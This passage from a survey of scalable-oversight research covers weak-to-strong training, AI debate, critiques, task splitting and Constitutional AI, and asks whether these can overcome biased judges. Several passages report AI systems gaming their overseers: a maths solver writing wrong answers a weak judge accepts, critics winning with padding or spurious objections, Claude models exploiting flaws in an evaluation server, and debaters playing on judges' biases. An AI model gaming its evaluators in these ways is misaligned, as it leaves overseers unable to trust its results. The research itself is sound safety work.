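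Li and Cai also show that the developer can't always tell from the teachers' labels whether training will help. They construct two worlds with the same inputs, teachers' labels and trained students. In one, a student's squared error is 3 lower than its teacher's, and in the other it is 1 higher. The developer can tell the worlds apart only with clean labels. The number of clean labels needed to choose between teachers depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, which is always fewer than the number of teachers, and does not grow with the size of the student's representation. These results cover linear learners, including ones built on a fixed pretrained representation, but not the full retraining of a language model.

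According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories attribute a student model's improvement over its teacher to greater capacity, different regularisation (limits on how closely the student can fit the data), or stopping training before the student absorbs the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on a weak teacher's labels, and its bounds on the student's performance depend on the teacher's quality.

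Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, study whether a strong model can converge on the truth when its weaker teacher is biased. They treat a pretrained model as a mixture of ways of answering, some of which the developer wants to bring out. They prove that in this setting, training the strong model directly on the teacher's labels leaves an error that more data doesn't remove. Showing it those labels as examples and asking it to write better ones also leaves such an error, because the model has no information about how the examples are biased. An idealised procedure that combines the teacher's labels with the pretrained model's own outputs does converge, which shows that the two sources can be sufficient together even when neither is sufficient alone. However, the procedure relies on strong assumptions about the mixture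 and may be impractical for real tasks.

### Experiments with systematic errors

Several recent experiments deliberately introduce the bias. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests that networks learn simple patterns first, so pretraining can help a model ignore scattered mistakes if it makes the right rule look simple. But a habit such as agreeing with the user is also simple, and it explains many labels at once. The paper proposes adding a description of the evaluator to each training example, then describing an ideal evaluator when people use the model.

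The first test used a small model trained on politically slanted answers. An AI grader judged 82.0% of the model's answers even-handed before this training and 49.8% afterwards. When each training example named the slant and the final prompt asked for an unbiased answer, the figure was 64.8%, so the descriptions reversed a little under half of the drop.

In the second test, a model checked simple additions and was rewarded even for accepting wrong answers. That reward ranged from half to one and a half times the reward for rejecting them. Without a description of how easily the evaluator could be swayed, the trained model accepted wrong answers 47.9% of the time, about as often as before training. With the description, the rate fell to 21.6% on average, though three of the nine training runs showed no such improvement. The model could presumably add single digits all along, but ordinary training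 gave it little incentive to use that ability. The method also requires the developer to know the evaluators' biases and describe them correctly, using information from outside the labels.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers that have learned a misleading pattern, for instance because nearly all the confident answers in their training data were correct. It separately varies the share of examples that break the pattern in the teacher's data and in the student's. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. This could work if the student is more often right when it is more confident, but it could also reinforce a bias that the student has learned well. Burns and colleagues tried a related filter, keeping only the labels that the supervisor was most confident about, and it helped only when the labels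 were very poor. *Trust Functions* (2026) also notes that confidently wrong labels can destabilise a student's training when the new data differ from the old.

Another approach is to leave out the judges and use a model's pretrained knowledge instead. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests a method that searches for a set of labels that fit together well according to a pretrained model. One task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators consistently agreed with one another but were right only 60% of the time. The method was right 80% of the time, as often as a model that had learned from the correct answers. Giving the model the human labels as examples led to worse results.

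The same researchers also built a task on which they expected the method to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing. The method can find only distinctions that are already prominent in the model, and the target distinction may not be one of them.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) show in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this is a practical problem. They gave a model two solutions to a maths problem and added a distraction to one at random, such as a character who agreed with it or extra punctuation. The more prominent the distraction, the more it reduced the methods' accuracy. Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning even when prompted about factual accuracy. Methods trained on correct labels for an easier task had similar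 trouble, combining several methods helped only partly, and no technique they tested was reliable.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent seven days improving methods for weak-to-strong training on small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. A group of Claude models then worked on the problem for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gain vanished in production. The Claude models could also choose methods by their scores on an evaluation server, which a developer without gold labels can't do. In a technical post on the work, Anthropic says the models exploited flaws in the scoring in ways its researchers had not anticipated.

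### When a learner can beat its labels

A model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on if the judges' mistakes are harder to learn than the truth. Pretraining can make the mistakes harder to learn, and so can limiting what the model can express or how long it trains.

This is compatible with the error floor, which exists when two possible targets would lead to the same feedback. The floor limits only a learner that has no other evidence. If medical textbooks contradict the confident answer, a model trained on them has evidence that the hurried raters' labels don't contain. Pretraining is in effect a second source of feedback, and its errors may differ from the raters'. It helps most with facts that someone has written down, and less when the target is what careful people would prefer on reflection, since much of the text comes from people with the same biases as the raters.

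More labels can also erase this advantage. Suppose a pretrained model initially gives a 60% vote for the correct answer a million times the probability of a 45% vote. Each label from the hurried raters multiplies the odds in favor of 45% by about 1.05 on average, so after roughly 300 labels the two are about equally likely. The model may still contain information about which answer is correct, but ordinary training rewards it for predicting the vote.

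A limit on what the model can express doesn't weaken in this way, but it is unlikely to keep the model from learning the biases researchers have measured in human judges, because a language model can easily represent whether an answer is long, sounds confident or agrees with the user. For biases like these, Yudkowsky's claim that models learn rater errors seems closer to the truth, even though models often correct errors that are scattered or hard to predict.

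A model that repeats its judges' mistakes may still be useful if the developer has some correct labels. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to fit a linear classifier to models' internal representations. The classifier's average accuracy was 72% on the original pretrained models and 78% after they had trained the models on weak labels, compared with 82% for models trained entirely on correct labels. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to extract from the representations, even though the models' own answers were less accurate.

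## Does debate between AI systems lower the floor?

The hurried raters get the medical pair wrong partly because they have little time to judge two whole answers. In a debate, two AI systems argue about the answers until their disagreement narrows to a point a person can check, such as the maximum dose printed in a drug's leaflet. If raters judge that point more accurately than they judged the original pair, the floor drops without any extra labels.

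In theory, debate can work very well as long as people judge the final points correctly. In experiments, people often judge more accurately after a debate. But few of these experiments can show whether debate reduces a bias that judges share, and many used an AI model in place of the human judge.

### How a debate reaches a checkable point

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game between two AI systems. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A person then decides which system gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so each does best by exposing the other's mistakes. The developer trains a system by having it play against itself many times. After training, it can answer questions without a debate.

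"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide how long a passport takes, which is much easier to check than the merits of two destinations. The judge may have felt sure at each earlier stage and been wrong, so the debate continues until neither side expects another statement to change the verdict.

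A debate follows only one line of argument, but Irving and colleagues argue that this line can represent all the others, because a well-trained debater would have used a better reply if it had one. They rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they present as something to test in each setting.

Suppose the hurried raters prefer the correct medical answer 45% of the time but read a dose in a leaflet correctly 90% of the time. Without debate, the majority of 11 verdicts is right only 37% of the time. If every debate about the pair ended with the rater reading the dose in the leaflet, a single verdict would be right 90% of the time and the majority of 11 more than 99.9% of the time.

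### What the theory requires of the judge

Irving and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised debate in which a fast algorithm replaces the human judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power. If both debaters play optimally, debate gives the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly an astronomical amount of time. A judge that only checks a proposed solution can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists believe NP is smaller than PSPACE.

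One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 1,048,576 (2^20). She gives a separate count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it in the same way, and they repeat the process. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

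Now suppose the judge mistakes 91, which is 7 × 13, for a prime but is right about every other number. This one mistake among a million numbers is enough to decide every debate on this question. The true count is 82,025, but Alice can claim 82,026 and always put the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Her other counts are correct, so Bob can only follow the dispute down to 91, where the judge sides with Alice. If Alice gives the true count instead, Bob can steer the dispute to 91 and win.

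The theorem still holds in this case because it treats the judge's verdicts as the truth. Debate recovers the answer this judge would reach by checking all million numbers, mistake included. Asking several judges would fix an occasional slip about 91, but not a mistake that most people make.

In an ordinary conversation, Bob could add that 91 is 7 × 13, and the judge could check the multiplication. Debate can therefore correct a bias when a further statement exposes the mistake and the judge accepts it. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post, takes a version of this as its basic assumption: if an argument is bad, there is an explanation of why it is bad, and the same applies to bad objections. But the explanation may not persuade the judge. For example, the hurried raters may go on trusting the confident answer even after Bob tells them that a confident tone is not evidence.

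### Letting one debater overrule the judge

One proposed remedy assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, without assuming anything about which ones. In the debate, Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overrule the judge's answers to up to a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when there is an argument for her claim that holds no matter which answers Bob overrules.

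If ε corresponds to 12 numbers in the prime example, the false claim of 82,026 primes now loses because Bob overrules the verdict on 91. The true claim of 82,025 also loses, since Bob can always change the total. But Alice can win by claiming that there are between 82,000 and 82,050 primes, because the judge's mistakes and Bob's changes can each move the count by at most 12, which together isn't enough to push it outside that range. The protocol therefore rejects some precise true claims in order to keep out false ones. The assumption resembles the limits on tampered data described earlier, except that here the developer deliberately lets one debater do the tampering.

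It is unclear which questions the error rate ε should cover. People may be wrong about only one in a million of the questions they normally meet, and trained debaters may still steer every argument to the ones people get wrong. The developer can see which questions the debaters end up asking, but cannot infer much about people's error rate on those questions from a low error rate on ordinary ones.

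Measuring ε is also difficult, because nobody can count the judges' mistakes on questions that have no gold labels. Teams of experts could spend much longer on a random sample, but they may make some of the same mistakes. The developer could instead raise ε until debate stops producing useful results and then lower it slightly, but this wouldn't ensure that the chosen value is safe.

Finally, many useful arguments may fail. A claim about one rare disease might depend on a few hundred questions out of many millions. If those questions make up less than a fraction ε of the total, Bob can overrule every verdict that supports the claim. Alice could then win only with an argument that doesn't depend on those verdicts. It is also uncertain how much of the result applies to real debaters, which all have limited computing power.

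### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 difficult sub-claims, one of which is false. Her opponent, Bob, may know the conclusion is wrong without knowing which sub-claim is false, and a random guess would find it only 1% of the time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

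In their protocol, Alice (the prover) breaks a claim into sub-claims, and Bob (the estimator), who no longer has to find the flaw, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If neither debater can locate a flaw, Bob wins. In the example, Bob can give each of the 100 sub-claims a 99% chance of being true. Alice can't show that any one estimate is wrong, but a hundred 1% chances of error are enough to leave the conclusion in doubt.

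Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, using computing power comparable to Alice's. An honest Alice can win only if the problem can be broken into sub-problems she can solve and the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims have little effect on the conclusion. The protocol will therefore reject some correct arguments, such as long ones in which every step is essential. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly in its main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

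*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this for the same class of problems. In its example, a claim is true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and will catch a false one about a quarter of the time. If Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, a single bad paper could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to individual mistakes.

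In an argument with three such steps, Bob's chance of exposing a dishonest Alice is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions will expose her 99% of the time. Checking every final question would take nearly a million verdicts. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. The guarantee also holds for every individual question, whereas the earlier one holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can succeed with substantially fewer queries if it can only query human judgement, not inspect how it works.

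These results address the debaters' limits but not the judge's biases, because both papers define the truth by people's answers to the final questions. A judge who rejects 5% of true final claims would almost certainly reject at least one from an honest Alice over 300 repetitions. A panel of judges would prevent this only if its members didn't make the same mistakes.

### Experiments in which the judge lacks information

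Most experiments report only average accuracy, which combines random errors with shared ones. To tell whether debate lowers the floor, an experiment has to separate the two, which requires many verdicts on the same debates.

Two proposals offer more informative measures. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) scores a method by how much it favours a truthful AI over a deceptive one. *Can we trust the judge*, a forum post, suggests modelling judges with signal detection theory, which separately measures a judge's ability to distinguish true claims from false ones and the judge's general tendency to accept claims. That tendency is only one form of bias, and a bias towards confident claims would need its own measure.

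In the first debate experiment, which involved no people, Irving and colleagues had two debaters take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Later experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested one- and two-turn debates with human debaters and judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that these short debates did not improve the judges' accuracy.

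Longer debates did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Skilled human debaters read a story that the judge could not see and quoted passages to the judge. The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Human judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

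An analysis of the judges' mistakes suggests that debate's advantage over consultancy came mostly from better access to evidence. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The dishonest side appealed to a judge's false intuition in 24% of the mistaken consultancies and 29% of the mistaken debates. Because debates led to fewer mistakes, these cases make up roughly 6% of all consultancy verdicts and 5% of all debate verdicts. If these figures are representative, debate hardly changed how often judges were misled by false intuitions.

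Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters, again with a text hidden from the judges. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, compared with 60% with neither the text nor a debate. Model judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without. Most of the remaining errors came from the honest debater, which often failed to quote a passage that would have settled the question. Training better debaters might fix this, though it would also improve the dishonest ones.

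These gains are large, and a lack of information can cause systematic error. But even an unbiased judge would do better after hearing quotations from a hidden text. The hurried raters have a different problem, since they can see both answers in full and still favour the confident one.

The results are less encouraging when judges can see everything the debaters see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models as judges on a wider range of tasks and found that, in this setting, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly. They also read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic problems, the judge had made a logical error. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw, but the judge failed to use the information. The theory rules out this situation by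 assuming a reliable judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also used model judges and found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This matters for shared biases because the debaters may have them too. A model that has picked up a popular misconception from human writing is unlikely to talk a judge out of it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect described in its title on subjective questions. If the same is true of factual questions, a debater that shares the judge's mistake will argue for it more persuasively than against it.

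### Judges who start with a false belief

Two experiments come closer to testing a known bias because the researchers measured participants' beliefs beforehand. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views judge claims about COVID-19. With debate, judges were right 70.1% of the time. Debate helped the biased judges less. Sceptics who began by misjudging the claims gained 4.7 percentage points in accuracy, while people with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2. AI models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%, so they don't seem to be reliable stand-ins for those people.

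Carro and colleagues ran the larger study, with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). They recruited judges so that about half began with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. They also tested AI models as judges and instructed some of them to adopt the false belief.

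| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.2, given the false belief | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Among human judges, debate corrected many more false beliefs than it introduced, and the improvement is unlikely to be chance. Consultancy did not help (accuracy was 51% before and 49% after). These results are some of the best evidence that debate can move people away from a false belief. But the debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so part of its gain may be a return towards the average. With roughly a hundred judges per group, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could also be chance.

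The study also provides a rough check on whether judges shared the remaining errors. Across two experimental groups that the researchers pooled, individual judges were right about 61% of the time after a debate. If their errors were independent and every question equally hard, a vote among three of them would be right about 66% of the time. Votes in small groups were actually right 62.5% of the time, but there were too few voting groups to tell whether shared errors caused the shortfall.

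The last three rows of the table are a more direct test because the researchers gave every judge the same bias. Across the five commercial models they tested, debate weakened the false belief in three and strengthened it in two. Even the most responsive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was still wrong about 80% of the time. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven did not reliably help, as one would expect when the judges share a bias. However, the researchers told the models both to answer from the false perspective and to change their minds if the debate was convincing. The results may therefore reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions, and they are weak evidence about people.

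### Debaters who play on the judge's biases

A debater trained to win will use whatever persuades the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people, each of whom read one debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, using extra length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies, or wording that anchored the judge on an early suggestion.

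These techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Since the shift occurred whether the side using them was right or wrong, it is a directed bias and not merely a loss of accuracy.

This shows that the biases can persist in a debate, but not whether debate reduces them, because nobody judged the stories without one. The researchers also rewrote one side's statements without updating the other's, so the opponent could not point out fallacies or padding, which is debate's main defence against them. Pointing them out might well help, since the 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people who spot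 manipulation may be more careful judges in the first place.

The researchers also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI models and put off none. This probably makes the effect larger than for a typical attempt, but training would also select for successful techniques, from far more attempts.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is weaker evidence that speaking order matters than it looks, because there were only four stories and the same side always spoke first in each, so two of the stories may have been easier. If order does matter, a developer can randomise it.

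### Training against a judge with fixed weaknesses

All of these experiments hold the debaters fixed, or nearly so. But the earlier results on optimisation suggest that small weaknesses in a judge can become large once a model trains against them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate slows this. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve maths problems using the verdicts of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was kept fixed. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which in this second role received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers had an answer key but did not use it for training in either version.

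Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With a critic, the judge's verdicts continued to match the answer key about as well as at the start, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not then decline. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The stability may be more valuable than the extra two points, since a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

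The critic can also exploit the judge. In early runs, critiques kept getting longer and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit also prevented the critic from explaining complicated mistakes properly. They think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

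This experiment is the most relevant to the error floor because it has a judge with systematic errors, a model that trains against them, and an independent record of the right answers. Debate made the errors harder to exploit without changing the judge. But the judge was an AI model, and the word limit worked because the researchers noticed one bias and knew how to block it. Human judges have other biases, and most questions that need human judgement have no answer key to show which ones a critic has found.

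## Do other forms of scalable oversight lower the floor?

The hurried raters misjudge the medical pair partly because they never find the false claim in the confident answer. A note pointing to the claim could change their verdict, but a second opinion from someone equally hurried probably would not. The test for other oversight methods is also what new information they give the judge about the target.

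Critiques and search results can supply facts that the judge missed. Splitting a task into parts lets the judge give each part more attention, though it adds no new facts. Written principles show the judge what their authors want, and a mechanical check replaces the judge on the questions it covers.

### AI-written critiques

A critique is a short comment on what is wrong with an answer. The judge still decides, so critiques reduce a bias only if true criticism of bad answers outweighs invented criticism of good ones.

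Suppose an AI critic points out the false claim in the confident answer 60% of the time and, independently, invents a fault in the correct answer 20% of the time. Hurried raters choose the correct answer 75% of the time if they see criticism only of the confident answer, 20% if they see criticism only of the correct one, and 45% otherwise. With this critic, they choose the correct answer 57% of the time overall, so a majority vote ranks the pair correctly. But if the critic has the raters' bias toward confident answers, and so points out the false claim only 20% of the time and invents a fault 60% of the time, they choose the correct answer only 35% of the time.

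*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether critiques from a language model help people find flaws in summaries. People wrote deliberately misleading summaries and recorded the flaw in each. Other people looked for problems, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without.

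The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the reported problems valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't. The extra problems were therefore about as likely to be valid as the rest. But people with help reported more problems, so the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

The model had learned to write critiques from the same pool of people it was helping, so it probably helped more by drawing their attention to flaws than by giving them new knowledge. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise some flawed answers without writing a critique that identified the flaw, so the judge never got that information.

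In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so the researchers knew what the critic should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The contractors missed bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they did not know the relevant software libraries. CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

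The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some reviewers may also have believed problems that the critic invented. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that invented problems sometimes lead trainers to mislabel answers.

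CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors on difficult competition problems. They had 20 minutes to choose between a correct program and a faulty one, and could not run either. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find these pairs, and the critic could not spot the mistakes in the faulty programs. Nobody trained a chatbot on the assisted labels, and McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones.

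OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a reviewer that could read the whole codebase and run the code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed changes. Running a program can provide new information, since its output may surprise both the code's writer and its reader.

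The reviewer and the AI that writes the code use the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots. The reviewer found fewer of the known bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code, and code authors acted on 46% of its comments on AI-written changes, compared with 53% on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that it remains similarly effective on both. But neither measure can reveal bugs that the reviewer and everyone else missed.

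### People who judge with AI help

In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using the human verdicts for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when people could see what the AI had found in its web searches.

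How much of the AI's work people saw made a large difference. These are the results for individual raters on the 280 sentences:

| What the AI showed | Raters' accuracy where the AI was right | Raters' accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus its reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

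Raters over-relied on the verdict, moving towards the AI's answer whether or not it was right. The quotations gave them evidence they could check themselves. But after more practice, raters' unaided individual accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. The assistant had apparently been making up for inexperience, which practice could also fix.

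Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much smaller gains on a wider range of questions, including science, long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of them correctly, and a majority vote of people answered 49.9% correctly. Passing selected questions to people raised the combined accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

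People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between their answers would have given about 78% accuracy. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions needed a person.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from adopting the AI's correct answers rather than catching its mistakes.

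People assisted by AI sometimes do better than either people or AI alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied a tool for checking the requirements for default judgments, which courts issue against defendants who do not respond. Reviewers who used the tool generally did better than both unassisted reviewers and the tool alone, and they caught most of its mistakes.

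That isn't the usual result. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) cites a review of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was more accurate than the person, the pair typically did worse than the AI alone.

Recchia and colleagues' own experiments suggest one reason. In one experiment, the researchers told people that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and showed some of them arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve accuracy overall, though it helped where GPT-4 was wrong. In a second experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in those answers even when they were wrong. More time for research may therefore make people more confident in a mistake the AI has suggested.

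### Splitting a task into parts

A person who cannot judge a long report may be able to judge each of its calculations and citations. *Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, extends this idea. People first judge an AI's work on a simple task, such as checking a citation, and their judgements train it as a helper. The helper then helps people judge a harder task, those judgements train a more capable helper, and so on. McAleese and colleagues describe AI critiques as only the first step of such a process.

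Splitting a task can remove mistakes that come from having too much to read. It does not correct a judge's false beliefs, and errors in the parts can build up.

If a conclusion requires every part to be right, small error rates compound. With 20 parts and judges who are independently right about each one 98% of the time, the chance that all 20 verdicts are right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. A judge who is right about the whole report 75% of the time would do better without splitting it. Raising the chance that all 20 verdicts are right above 90% requires about 99.5% accuracy on each part.

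If the judge adds up scores for the parts, random errors partly cancel, but errors that push every score in the same direction do not. Twenty independent errors of about 1 point each typically put the total off by √20, or about 4.5, points. If the judge also gives each part one point too many for its confident tone, that adds 20 points to the total.

Recursion can also pass on mistakes. If each of five generations of helpers inherits every mistake from the one before and gets another 2% of the remaining questions wrong, the last generation is wrong about 10% of the time.

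Xu and colleagues tested splitting without the recursion. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine smaller ones, sent people the ones it was unsure of, and combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages, 18 points on a set of very hard academic questions and 10 points on factual questions that required a search. It fell by 41.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures come from fewer than 200 questions across eight sources, so the exact sizes of these changes are unreliable.

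Splitting made no difference to the detection of deception, and random error can't explain why. Whoever chooses the parts decides what the judge looks at, and here the model left out the relevant question. Given a conversation in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, its questions to people were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and never about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

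### AI feedback based on written principles

Developers can also replace most of the human judges with a model that applies written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using principles such as being helpful, harmless and honest. An AI judge then compares answers using the principles, and its choices replace human labels in training.

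An AI judge does not get tired or rush comparisons at the end of a shift. The principles also contain information about the target that a hurried rater might lack or ignore. A principle against rewarding unsupported confidence, for instance, could correct the bias in the medical example if the AI judge knows enough medicine to see which claim lacks support.

The AI judge's own biases still affect how it interprets the principles. GPT-4o, for instance, favoured longer answers more than people did. The people who write the principles also bring in their own values and may overlook things. If one model produces every label, its biases can't cancel out against those of other judges.

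*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) reports that different models agreed on 67% of critiques written under Constitutional AI, compared with 99.7% of verdicts from rules written as computer code. Ball's company developed the coded rules, and models can agree and still be wrong.

In Ball's test, human annotators agreed 63.2% of the time when asked whether an answer was good medical advice, and 84.7% of the time when asked whether it recommended only approved drugs and mentioned reasons not to take them. But an answer that meets the second criterion can still misdiagnose the patient. Precise principles make judges more consistent partly because they replace the question the developer cares about with an easier one.

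### Tests and proof checkers

A mechanical check can replace human judges entirely, as in training on checkable answers (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). The check provides direct information about the target, as the answer key did for the GSM8K problems described earlier.

Many questions cannot be checked this way. Ball cites an analysis by Su and colleagues (2025) in which only 60.3% of mathematical problems had a single numerical answer that simple rules could check. For complex questions across several subjects, the share was 45.4%.

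Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that the gap between the check and the aim can disappear in mathematics. If the aim is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker accepts exactly the outputs the developer wants. Someone still has to make sure the theorem states what they meant to ask.

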